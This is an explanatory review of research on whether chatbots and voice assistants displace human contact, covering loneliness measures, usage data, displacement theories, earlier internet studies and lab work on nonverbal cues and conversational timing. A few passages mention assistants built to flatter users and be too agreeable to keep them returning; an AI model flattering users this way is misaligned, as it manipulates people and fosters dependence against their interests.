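# Do AI chatbots and virtual assistants reduce human contact, and does that harm immersive platforms?

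## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A conversational agent is software that holds a conversation in text or speech. ChatGPT, the Alexa speaker on a kitchen shelf and the characters on Character.AI all fit that description, and people now bring them questions and worries that they would once have taken to a friend, a colleague or a relative. Some researchers and commentators believe that this habit costs people human company. Their claim has three links:

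1. People use conversational agents in place of other people.
2. The replacement is poorer, because it lacks nonverbal cues (what face, gaze, gesture, distance, tone and timing convey) and spontaneity (interruptions, changes of subject, jokes, chance meetings).
3. Users therefore become lonelier, and platforms that exist for meeting other people lose their value.

Writers often assert only one of these at a time. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* describes people turning to machines for companionship they do not get from each other. The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy* concerns the quality of the exchange, arguing that people read a friend's state from face and body even when the friend cannot put it into words, whereas a chatbot has no inner state to read. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan told The Atlantic, as MediaPost reports, that real people push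 back, get tired and change the subject. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* warns that relying on chatbots for company may only increase loneliness. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports for the Pew Research Center that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support, though an opinion poll cannot show whether they are right.

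Each link in the claim can hold or fail separately. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe might otherwise have called their mother or opened a cookbook. A conversation with a chatbot may be poorer than one with a friend and still leave a person less lonely than talking to no one. Chatbots could also reduce human contact without replacing any particular conversation. Louis Fréget, an economist who ran a large French trial of chatbots, suggested to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, that a chatbot conversation may prolong brooding and so make someone less inclined to go out. And a virtual world could lose regular users who were bored with its software-run characters, but those users might be no lonelier than before because they now met elsewhere.

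### Agents and virtual worlds

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant | A conversational agent for many kinds of task, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | Asking ChatGPT what to cook with leftover rice |
| Companion chatbot | A conversational agent for friendship, romance or role-play, such as Replika or Character.AI | Telling a Replika "friend" about the day before going to sleep |
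| Voice assistant | A spoken assistant in a speaker or phone, such as Alexa | Asking Alexa for the weather while getting dressed |
| Immersive platform | A shared three-dimensional world that people enter through a headset or a screen | Joining schoolfriends in a Roblox game |
| Social VR | An immersive platform whose main purpose is meeting other people | Spending an evening in a VRChat bar and talking to whoever comes in |
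| Avatar | A figure in a virtual world that a person controls | The cartoon fox that a VRChat user wears, which waves when she waves |
| AI character | A figure in a virtual world that software controls | A shopkeeper in an online game who answers players' questions in his own words |

Whether a chatbot is an assistant or a companion depends on its use as much as its design. On Character.AI, people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and invented therapists. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with the platform's chatbots. In the second of two surveys, 42.3% of those still using chatbots described a supportive companion, and 40.5% described a tool, an assistant or a system. People also use general-purpose assistants as companions when they confide in them.

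An avatar and an AI character can look identical on the screen, but only the avatar has a person behind it. This difference matters for social presence, the sense of being with another mind, which is easy to confuse with nonverbal cues. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, told Fortune that connections made through typed language are weaker and evoke fewer positive emotions than those made face to face. That limitation comes from typing, so it also affects two friends who text each other. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that a conversation with a chatbot does not give the sense of being known by another person. A better voice or a more expressive face might make up for the limits of typing without providing that sense. The distinction matters in social VR because a headset that tracks head and hands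 restores some of the gesture and interpersonal distance that text removes, for both avatars and AI characters.

### Loneliness, isolation and wellbeing

Loneliness is the feeling of having less company, or poorer company, than a person wants. Social isolation is having few contacts with other people, whether or not they mind. A widower with one close friend may be isolated but content, and a student in a crowded residence may be lonely. Wellbeing is broader than either and means how well a person's life is going by their own report.

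Researchers measure loneliness by questionnaire, most often with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which the psychologist Daniel Russell last revised in 1996. It has twenty questions, including ones about how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out or feels isolated from other people.

People answer each question on a four-point scale from "never" to "always", and the total runs from 20 to 80. None of the questions contains the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Three of the questions also form a short version for large surveys. According to an essay in Fortune (2026), around half of US adults reported these three feelings when the American Psychological Association asked about them in 2025, and about 37% of Americans have moderate to severe loneliness. Both figures can be true because the number depends on how lonely someone must be before a researcher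 counts them.

Measuring isolation requires counting contacts. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people each day how many others they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. They also drew on a scale by the gerontologist James Lubben, which measures how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least monthly, can confide in and can call on for help. To measure wellbeing, both they and Zhang and colleagues used questionnaires on "thriving", with statements such as "My life has a clear sense of purpose". Those questionnaires also cover relationships, so a wellbeing score is not wholly independent of a loneliness score.

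Loneliness and isolation should be measured separately because a chatbot could reduce one while increasing the other. The Stanford Social Innovation Review, responding to a Harvard study in which companion chatbots eased loneliness, asked whether more isolation is an acceptable trade for curing loneliness. Someone who feels better after an hour with Replika, and so does not ring a friend, would score as less lonely and more isolated. Chatbots could also create emotional dependence, which means needing the agent for comfort to the point of distress when it is absent. A loneliness questionnaire can miss this because a dependent user may feel they have enough company as long as the service is running.

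### How many people use agents, and for what

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users by November 2026, after adding 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). About 250 million people speak to it each week, including those who only dictate their messages, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a radio station's copy of an ABC News report, cites Pew figures showing that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot by February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used one daily. Searching for information was the most common use, followed by work.

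OpenAI publishes a breakdown of what people type into ChatGPT, using a language model to sort a million messages a month by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers the data up to September 2026. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and questions about health and fitness, was the largest category at 28.1%. Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and help with programming, maths and data 4.6%. Work accounted for 32.2% of messages, down from 51.6% in July 2024. The sample excludes business accounts, anyone under 18 and people who refused to let OpenAI train on their data.

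Few ChatGPT messages are openly social. A 2025 analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by OpenAI and academic economists found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. United Nations University notes that games and role-play added 0.4%. The same analysis also sorted messages by purpose into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%), according to BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* Expressing is a looser measure of social use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines it as stating views or feelings without seeking information or action, so the 11% includes a good deal that is not companionship.

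Brookings repeats a claim from the Harvard Business Review that therapy and companionship are the top use of AI. The claim is based on posts in online forums such as Reddit and Quora. People post about uses they find worth discussing, and few would start a thread about rewording an email, so message records are a better guide to how much AI is used for each purpose.

Independent records show a somewhat higher share than OpenAI's 1.9%, though it is still low. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* collected 3.4 million conversations from a panel of US adults between July 2025 and June 2026. Health in the broad sense came up in 22% of them, and emotional support made up 20% of that group, or about 4% of all conversations. Among the regular ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues recruited, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 3.2% of conversations. These percentages are not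 directly comparable, because the classifiers used different categories and OpenAI counted messages rather than conversations. One long confiding conversation may contain forty messages.

A small share of messages can also involve a large share of people. Only about a fifth of Zhao and colleagues' participants said they had never used AI for social purposes. ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, and 1.9% of that is nearly 50 million. The practical guidance category may matter as well, since people also ask each other for advice on a recipe or a rash. If practical requests like these can cause displacement (a fall in human contact caused by use of an agent), the 1.9% understates the share of messages that could cause it.

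ChatGPT's records of adult users don't cover teenagers or companion apps. A nationally representative 2025 survey, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that roughly three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. Having tried a companion does not mean that a teenager depends on it. Gizmodo reports that Common Sense Media, a US organisation that studies children's media use, found that about one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships.

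### How to judge the studies

Suppose a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have gone looking for something to talk to. The second explanation is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Something else, such as moving to a new city, may also have caused both the loneliness and the heavy chatbot use. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

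Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, so they could account for how people were doing at the start. But a change in someone's life between the two surveys can still affect both chatbot use and wellbeing, and those who answer the second survey may differ from those who do not.

Random assignment means that researchers use chance to decide who uses the chatbot and who does not. The two groups therefore start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, using the chatbot caused the difference. The comparison becomes less reliable if many people drop out, particularly if more leave one group than the other.

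What a trial can show depends on the instructions given to its control group, the people who do not get the treatment. In the French trial, half of 12,365 adults held personal conversations with chatbots for four weeks while the rest went about their normal days, so it compares chatbots with ordinary life. Another experiment compared a chatbot with a person by having first-year students text either a chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it, for two weeks in the treatment group and one day in the control group. They restricted the control group briefly partly to limit the tendency of participants to report what they think the researchers hope to hear.

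Because studies use different questionnaires, researchers often report a standardised effect, the difference between groups in standard deviations of the measure:

standardised effect = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. If it is ten points on the UCLA scale, an effect of 0.1 is one point out of a possible range of sixty, or about the same as changing one of the twenty answers from "sometimes" to "rarely". This is a small effect. It would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th or the 54th, depending on its direction, while an effect of 0.5 would move them to about the 31st or the 69th.

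Small effects take large trials to detect. A trial that measures people once, at the end, needs around 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Measuring the same people repeatedly lowers that number, but finding no difference in a trial of a hundred people is still very weak evidence against an effect of this size.

Small changes in loneliness can still matter when many people share them. An estimated 37% of Americans are moderately or severely lonely. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score rose by 0.1 of a standard deviation, the share above the same cut-off would rise to about 41%. Few people would notice the change in themselves, but in a country with more than 250 million adults, it would put about ten million more above the cut-off.

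## Theories of how talking to machines could reduce or increase human contact

The oldest theory of displacement is that a day has a fixed number of hours, so an hour with an agent replaces an hour of something else, possibly time with other people. In *Internet Use Said to Cut Into TV Viewing and Socializing* (Markoff, 2004), Norman Nie, a Stanford political scientist who studied the early internet, says that "time is hydraulic". Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to companion chatbots, and add that a chatbot may take attention as well as time away from other people.

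The theory does not specify which activity people give up. In *Where Does the Time Go?*, Hall, Johnson and Ross draw two principles from research on the spread of television. First, a new medium mostly replaces whatever served the same purpose. In the 1950s, for example, cinema attendance fell, and children read fewer comics and listened to less radio. Second, a new medium tends to take up unstructured time rather than time spent on work or school. If agents follow the same pattern, someone who asks ChatGPT for train times would probably have looked at a website otherwise, while someone who tells a Replika about a bad day might have told a friend.

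An agent can also reduce a person's contact with others without taking up much of their time. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. In direct displacement, the user asks the agent a question they would otherwise have asked another person. The other person may be asleep or busy, or may think less of the user for asking, and using an agent avoids these problems. In incidental displacement, the agent takes over a task that used to bring people together as a by-product. For example, two colleagues who would have spent twenty minutes thinking up names for a project no longer need to meet.

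### Preference and practice

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people rarely set out to confide in a general-purpose assistant but come to do so through habit. A worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who provoked it, and gets a warmer reply than expected. The worker now sees the assistant as something to confide in, and takes the next complaint there first. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones easier and others harder. It also happens between people, when one sympathetic colleague gradually replaces other confidants. They expect the effect to be stronger with an assistant because, unlike friends, it is never tired or distracted. Companies that profit from time spent and return visits also have a reason to make their assistants flatter users and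 remember personal details.

A month-long trial with ChatGPT shifted people's stated preferences in this direction, but they may not act on those preferences.

Shi and colleagues also suggest that people who take their feelings to an agent may get less practice at the skills close relationships need. This would be the slowest of the routes, since contact has to fall before anyone gets out of practice. It could also be the hardest to reverse, because someone who has become awkward in conversation stays awkward for a while after deleting the app.

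### Routes to more contact

Agents could also increase contact, most obviously by saving time. If a report takes one hour instead of two, the writer has an hour free for lunch with a friend. This works only if people spend the saved time with others, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. When many people stopped commuting during the pandemic, they spent the extra time working, according to Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher quoted in the University of Kansas's *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says* (2022). Zhao and colleagues' trial tested the idea on AI users by recording both their working hours and their social hours.

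An agent may also help someone prepare for a conversation they have been dreading. Shi and colleagues mention people who use an agent to draft an apology to a partner or work out what to ask a doctor. They give these as occasions when a user slides into seeking comfort from the machine, but the same session could lead to a better talk with the partner if the user sends the apology instead of feeling calmer and letting the matter drop.

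Agents could also make meetings easier to arrange. The time-use researcher Jonathan Gershuny suspected that the internet did this, and said in Science News' *The Social Net* that it "makes going out more efficient". An agent that finds a restaurant and drafts the invitation might do the same.

Finally, a person awake at three in the morning with no one to ring loses no conversation by talking to a chatbot. Internet researchers called the general form of this idea social compensation, meaning that people with the least company gain the most from a new technology. The rival "rich get richer" idea was that sociable people gain more, because they have the skills and the friends to make good use of it. People with little company may also become more isolated if they stop looking for it, even if a chatbot eases their loneliness.

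### The dispute over the internet and social media

Most of these arguments are older than chatbots. In 1995 and 1996 the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues gave families in Pittsburgh computers and internet access, recorded their use, and surveyed them before and after. *Internet paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. People who used the internet more had larger declines in conversation with family at home and in the size of their social circles, and larger increases in loneliness and depression. Kraut's team called this a paradox because people used the internet largely to communicate, which normally does them good.

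In an early national survey of 4,113 adults, Americans also reported spending less time with friends and family as their internet use grew, according to Stanford News Service's *Study offers early look at how Internet is changing daily life* (2000).

Kraut's team then followed up with 208 of the original participants from the Pittsburgh families. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reported that the harm had faded. A chapter based on the same work, by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, reported that loneliness and depressive symptoms rose with internet use in the first period. In the second, loneliness had no link with use, depressive symptoms fell with it, and only stress still increased.

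The team also followed more than 400 people in households that had just bought a computer or a television. They tried to run an experiment by giving free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers, but within six months 84% of the other half had got online on their own, so the team again compared heavier users with lighter ones. This time, heavier use was associated with larger social circles and more face-to-face contact with friends and family. Across the whole sample, the only activity at home that declined over the year was watching television.

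Kiesler and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. First, the families studied earlier were unusually well connected socially, and few of their friends and relatives were online in 1995, so the internet may have drawn them away from people they already knew. Second, the internet had changed by 1998. The number of Americans with access at home had more than quadrupled, and instant messaging had arrived. The researchers could not separate the effect of these changes from that of users becoming more experienced. They also remained concerned about some users, because extraverts became less lonely with more use while introverts became lonelier. This fits the "rich get richer" idea that people who are already sociable benefit most.

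Nie still defended displacement, and looked at where and when people went online. His 2002 study with Sunshine Hillygus used time diaries, in which people record what they did through the day. Internet use at home was associated with much less time with friends and family, especially at weekends, while use at work had no such effect, according to Stanford News Service's *Stanford launches new academic journal on IT and society*. Other papers in the same issue of the journal appeared to disagree. *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability*, a later account by Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008), adds that people who used the internet at work spent less time with colleagues. Internet use seemed to reduce time with whoever was nearby. By the same logic, using an assistant at the office would mostly reduce time with colleagues, and using a companion chatbot in the evening would mostly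 reduce time with family.

Estimates of how much social time is lost to the internet differ widely. Nie's 2004 survey found that each hour online reduced family time by 23.5 minutes and television time by 10, according to ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time*. Wallsten (2015), in *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online*, used US government time diaries from 2003 to 2011 and found that each hour of online leisure was associated with three fewer minutes of socialising and about nine fewer minutes of television and video. The television figures are close, but Nie's figure for family time is almost eight times Wallsten's for socialising. Definitions may explain part of the gap. An evening watching television with one's family is family time, but a diary that sorts the day by activity may record it only as television. Nie also counted all time online, including time at work,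 whereas Wallsten counted only leisure.

Both figures are correlations, and a third factor could produce them. Anderson and Tracey (2002), in *Digital Living*, found little change in how British people used their time that they could attribute to getting an internet connection. They suggested that a change in someone's life may prompt them both to get connected and to rearrange their day. They also thought "internet usage" was too broad a category to analyse because it covers very different activities, and the same objection applies to "AI use".

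Social media revived the dispute. In *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being*, Hall and Liu (2022) found very little direct or causal evidence that social media takes time from face-to-face contact, and concluded that it most likely displaces other media. Hall plotted government surveys from the United States, Britain and Australia between 1995 and 2021. Face-to-face time fell at a similar rate in all three countries, but the decline began well before social media. He thought long hours of work and commuting were a more likely cause.

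In an earlier experiment, Hall and his colleagues randomly assigned daily social media users to carry on as usual or to give up social media for between one and four weeks, and asked everyone to keep a diary. The 135 people in the final sample averaged 72 minutes a day on social media when free to use it. Those who abstained spent more time browsing the web, working, doing housework and looking after children, but not measurably more time with friends or family. Some wrote that they had texted, called or met people more, which the diary's broad category for socialising may have missed.

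Hall and colleagues caution that what people do after quitting may not be what they gave up when they started. The same caution applies to trials of AI abstinence. Someone who stopped ringing a friend two years ago may not start again within a fortnight.

The precedent of the internet and social media is only partly reassuring about chatbots. It shows that an effect measured in a technology's first years can fade, and that comparisons of heavy and light users can give opposite results within a few years. But the internet became more useful for socializing in the late 1990s because more friends and relatives joined it, whereas a friend who opens a ChatGPT account becomes no easier to reach. Social media also turned out to compete mainly with other screen use, and Hall and colleagues compare using it to people-watching. A chatbot answers questions and responds when people confide in it, so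 it is a closer substitute for a friend or colleague than a social media feed is.

### Why small exchanges matter

Most research on whether the internet displaces human contact measured the minutes people spent with others, usually friends and family. That measure would miss much of the contact a general-purpose AI assistant might replace, such as asking a colleague a quick question or asking a shop worker which drill to buy. These exchanges take a minute or two and are often with people the asker barely knows.

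Zhao and colleagues cite two papers on the benefits of brief social exchanges. "Is Efficiency Overrated?" (Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn, 2014) reported that minimal social interactions lead to a sense of belonging and positive feelings. Gul Gunaydin and colleagues (2021) linked minimal interactions with strangers to greater wellbeing. If these findings are right, an assistant that spares someone ten short conversations a day may save time but take away some of these benefits.

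Practical requests also keep relationships going. A man who rings his sister to ask how long to roast a chicken will probably hear about her week. In the 1990s, Kiesler and colleagues noticed that people with more social support gained more computer skill, possibly because relatives often needed each other's help with the machines. ChatGPT can now answer most of those questions, so people may have fewer reasons to call. The sister may lose contact even if she has never used an agent herself, and a study that surveys only users will miss that loss.

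### An invented example

Suppose three people each spend an hour a day with an agent. The made-up figures below show what each would otherwise have done with that hour.

| What the hour replaced | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, alone | 40 min | 30 min | 10 min |
| Searching the web, alone | 20 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| A call to a friend | 0 | 0 | 40 min (one call) |
| Questions to colleagues | 0 | 10 min (five questions) | 0 |
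| **Human contact lost per day** | **none** | **10 min, five conversations** | **40 min, one conversation** |

Anna, Ben and Carla would all give the same answer to a survey that asked how long they used AI each day. Yet Anna has lost no contact, Carla has lost the most time with people, and Ben has lost the most conversations, 25 over a five-day week. Whether a researcher worried more about Carla or Ben would depend on whether the study measured minutes or conversations.

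Small changes in the assumptions alter the result. If Anna used to watch half of her television with her partner, she loses 20 minutes of company a day. If the agent does in 20 minutes what would have taken her 40 on the web, she saves 20 minutes, and her human contact rises if she spends them with a neighbour.

Averages can hide these differences. Wallsten's average loss of three minutes of socialising per hour online could mean that everybody loses three minutes, or that one person in twenty loses the whole hour and the rest lose nothing. The second case would be much more serious for the person affected.

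### What each theory predicts

Several of these theories could be true at once, for different people or for the same person at different times of day, so a study that reports only the net change in contact cannot distinguish between them. But they predict different things about who is affected, how quickly, and what happens when the agent is no longer available.

| Theory | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
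|---|---|---|
| Agents take time from people | The more hours a day someone uses an agent, the more contact they lose, whatever they use it for | Heavy users regain no more contact than light users when they stop |
| Agents answer questions that people used to answer | People ask each other less, even if their total social time hardly changes | Questions to agents rise and questions to people hold steady |
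| Agents take over shared tasks | People who use agents only for practical tasks lose contact too | Only people who use agents for company lose contact |
| People learn to prefer the agent | The preference grows over months, and people choose the agent even when a friend is free | People turn to agents only when nobody is available |
| People lose practice | Conversation becomes harder, and stays harder for a time after someone gives up the agent | Contact and ease in conversation recover as soon as the agent goes |
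| Agents free time for company | People who lose access to an agent work longer and socialise less | They socialise as much as before, or more |
| Agents help people rehearse | Users go on to have the difficult conversation | Users feel better and never have it |
| Agents help those who have nobody | Isolated people become less lonely and see no fewer people | Isolated people become lonelier, or stop looking for company |

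## Laboratory studies of what conversation with a machine lacks

If people replace some human conversation with chatbot conversation, what they lose depends on how much worse the chatbot conversation is. Experiments can separate the effect of typing from the effect of talking to a machine. Some researchers have pairs of people talk through different media, so that any difference comes from the medium. Others keep the words the same and change only who people believe wrote them.

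### What face, voice and gesture add

According to *Facial Signals and Social Actions in Multimodal Face-to-Face Interaction*, questions and answers come with different facial signals, most of them early in the speaker's turn, which may help a listener recognise a question before it ends. *Gestures speed up responses to questions* reports that people answer sooner when a question comes with a gesture that depicts a thing or an action, such as raising an imaginary glass. Speakers often look at the listener as they finish, which helps show that it is the listener's turn to speak. Tone of voice conveys mood and intention. Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026), in *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, cite earlier research in which people judged someone's state of mind more accurately from hearing the words than from reading them.

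Text removes all of this. To measure the effect on bonding, Sherman, Michikyan and Greenfield (2013, *The effects of text, audio, video, and in-person communication on bonding*) brought 29 pairs of close friends, all young women at university, into a laboratory for four five-minute conversations: in person, by video, by voice alone and by instant message. After each one, both friends rated how bonded they had felt on a scale from 0 to 8. The researchers also filmed them and coded their smiles, laughter, nods and hand gestures.

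Both measures were highest in person, followed by video, voice and text. On a combined score for the four behaviours, the averages were 2.24, 1.21, −0.73 and −2.72, and each drop was larger than chance would explain. The friends' own ratings were less clear-cut. Text scored lower than both video and meeting in person, and voice scored lower than meeting in person, but the smaller drop from voice to text could have been chance. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether video scored lower than meeting in person.

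Behaviour dropped partly because people cannot gesture with their hands while typing. People also say less in five minutes of typing than in five minutes of talking, though friends who text all day might make up the difference. Even by text, friends rated their bonding in the upper half of the scale on average. They smiled and nodded at their screens when nobody could see them, and those who used more emoticons, capitals and typed laughter felt closer.

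Strangers connect less by text too. Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Not such fast friends?*, randomly assigned 286 pairs of strangers to meet face to face or text each other, and to have either an intimate conversation or small talk. People felt more connected after talking face to face, and also after intimate conversation, which helped about as much by text as in person. But people confided less when they texted, and those who confided less found their partner less responsive and felt less close.

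Voice alone seems to provide much of the connection that text lacks. In an experiment described in the University of Texas at Austin's *Phone calls create stronger bonds than text based communications*, strangers asked each other personal questions by live text chat, voice or video. They had expected to feel as connected by text as by phone, but felt closer when they talked, whether or not they could see each other.

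Bevis and colleagues found the same among people who disagreed. In their first experiment, 292 people discussed a divisive issue with someone who held the opposing view. Average ratings of mutual understanding were 4.95 by voice, 4.79 by video and 4.30 in writing. Speaking, with or without video, raised understanding by about half a standard deviation over writing and also reduced conflict. In three further experiments with 1,194 people, speaking again improved understanding, by 0.38 standard deviations. The reduction in conflict was smaller, at 0.16 standard deviations, and was clear in only one of the three experiments.

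These results suggest that talking to a spoken chatbot should feel richer than talking to a typed one, and that adding a face on a flat screen may make little further difference. But every voice in these experiments belonged to a person. Testing whether a synthetic voice has the same effect requires experiments with chatbots, such as a four-week trial that compared voice with text.

### What a quick reply tells the other person

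In conversation, the usual gap between one person's turn and the next is about 200 milliseconds, a third of the time people need to name an object. To reply that quickly, people must predict how a sentence will end and prepare their answer while they are still listening.

In *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (2022), Templeton, Chang and colleagues tested whether quick replies are a sign that two people feel connected. They recorded 322 ten-minute conversations among 66 people, most of whom had never met. Afterwards each person watched the recording and rated, moment by moment, how connected they had felt.

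People felt more connected and enjoyed themselves more in conversations with shorter gaps between turns, and also during the quicker half-minutes within a conversation. Those who replied fastest on average left their partners feeling most connected. Connection fell as gaps lengthened, with regression coefficients of −0.28 across conversations and −0.63 across people. The partner's speed mattered more than a person's own. Twenty-two participants returned for another 65 conversations with close friends, and they again felt more connected in the quicker moments.

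People who already get on may reply faster because they find each other easier to predict, so these correlations do not show that speed creates connection. The researchers then took short clips from six of the conversations and edited only the silences, cutting them to a fifth of their length or doubling them. The 450 people who listened thought the speakers were enjoying themselves more and were more connected in the fast versions. Doubling the silences made the conversations seem less enjoyable than the originals but not clearly less connected. The experiment shows that listeners treat speed as a sign of connection, but not that two people would grow closer if something sped up their replies.

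*High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, published in 2025, found that people who showed more signs of good listening also replied faster, as did their partners. Slow replies are harder to interpret, because long silences are awkward between strangers but not between friends, according to *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*. *Timing in Conversation*, a 2023 review, treats it as an open question why people time their turns so tightly in casual conversation, given the effort it takes.

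Someone who answers within a fifth of a second must have been following closely, but a chatbot's speed doesn't show this because it depends on its computers and its developers' choices. Developers may even want to slow a chatbot down. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* notes that customers with a problem want fast answers, while a moderate delay may make a companion chatbot seem more human. Users could mistake a delay set by developers for time spent thinking.

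### Why waiting for a prompt limits spontaneity

A typed chatbot normally works in a fixed cycle:

1. The user writes a message and sends it. Until then the system has nothing to respond to, and the user's hesitations and deleted drafts never reach it.
2. The system treats the message as finished and generates a complete reply.
3. The system stops and waits for the next message.

In this cycle, the chatbot receives nothing until the user has finished, so it cannot interrupt or say "mm-hm" or "no!" halfway through a story. Without these responses, which linguists call backchannels, the storyteller cannot tell which part is dull or confusing and adjust. The chatbot's silence between messages also conveys no reaction, because it occurs whatever the user has said, whereas a friend's silence may mean shock, tact or disapproval.

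The user also chooses most of the subjects, since each reply answers the message before it. A chatbot can end with a question or add a tangent, but it has had no day of its own to talk about. The user always starts the conversation, unless the company has programmed the app to send the first message. These limits follow from how the software works. The timing experiments only partly show how much people mind them.

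Older voice systems kept the same cycle but also had to guess when the user had finished speaking. A system that relies on silence as the cue will cut off a person who pauses to find a word.

Newer speech models are full-duplex, meaning they process incoming sound while producing their own. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced one such model, GPT-Live, in ChatGPT. It replaced a turn-based voice system that had 150 million weekly users, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026). Sweezy (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*, compares the delays GPT-Live removed to those of a walkie-talkie. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* that other companies could build the model into their own products.

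Researchers now test these models on conversational timing. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a common test, Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays a user's speech to a model and checks four behaviours:

- staying quiet when the user merely pauses
- giving backchannels at about the moments a person would
- taking the turn promptly when the user finishes
- responding relevantly when the user interrupts

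A later version adds harder cases, such as a third person speaking to the user or a conversation in the background.

*Context Spanning* (2026) compared four systems and found uneven results. Two took the turn after about 0.07 seconds, quicker than people usually do, while another took 1.3 seconds. One system produced a backchannel (a brief murmur of acknowledgement) about every seven seconds, while the others produced one every 40 seconds, every 83 seconds and every 17 minutes. Making backchannels more frequent also made the system take over the turn more often when it should only have produced a backchannel.

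*TurnBench* (2026) tested 14 systems on detecting when a speaker has finished or is being interrupted. The best caught 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds, and 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of 994 milliseconds. An assistant that relied on it would typically keep talking for about a second after the user broke in. False alarms were most common in casual conversation, the kind that matters most for company, where the systems mistook encouragement such as "yeah" and "right" for interruptions.

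By late 2026, speech models had removed much of the delay and made interruption possible. But Full-Duplex-Bench mostly tests how a model reacts to the user, so a model could score perfectly without ever changing the subject, making an unprompted joke or starting a conversation.

Critics also describe machine conversation as predictable and too agreeable. Shi and colleagues cite companies' incentives as a reason to expect flattery, but they did not measure how models talk. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) provide a small measurement of variety in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They compared answers to the same eight personal questions from six people and from six fictional students created by PaLM 2, a Google language model. The total length of the answers had a standard deviation of 46 words among the people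 and 19 among the fictional students. However, the fictional students differed slightly more in how much they disclosed. Six characters from a model used in early 2024 are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### When AI helps people write to each other

Conversational agents also affect conversations between people by suggesting or polishing their messages. The review *Human 2.0?* describes a randomised trial in which some participants received AI suggestions while they replied to people seeking emotional support. The empathy expressed in their replies increased more than in the control group's, especially among participants who had at first found it difficult to reply empathetically. The researchers saw no sign that participants relied on the tool too much. But a writer can express more empathy in a message without understanding the reader any better.

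Readers also find replies less empathetic when they suspect that AI was involved. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, published in January 2026, describes an experiment in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labeled each as human or AI. Participants rated the replies labeled human as more empathetic, but the more they suspected that the person had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people likewise rated medical advice as 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when they believed it came from AI instead of a human, and 0.26 less when they believed that a human had worked with AI.

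An AI-polished apology could therefore be better written but mean less to the recipient. Neither experiment involved friends or partners, who know each other's style and might notice the change sooner or forgive it. Haupt's *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* describes people using AI to draft apologies and break-up texts, and quotes Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology expert who believes AI is changing the foundations of relationships. It gives examples and expert opinion but no data on how often AI-written messages help or hurt a relationship.

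### A partner with no life to disclose

Friends usually become close by taking turns confiding in each other. One admits to a fear, the other admits to something similar, and each now knows something that could embarrass the other. A chatbot has no childhood, illness or family quarrel to offer in return, so it can only listen or make something up.

Kleinert and colleagues tested how close people feel to a partner whose answers are invented. They used a written version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer a series of increasingly personal questions and read each other's answers. The participants, 492 German university students, thought the exchange was live, but all the answers they read had been written in advance, either by real students or by PaLM 2 playing fictional students. Afterwards, each participant showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing from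 nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

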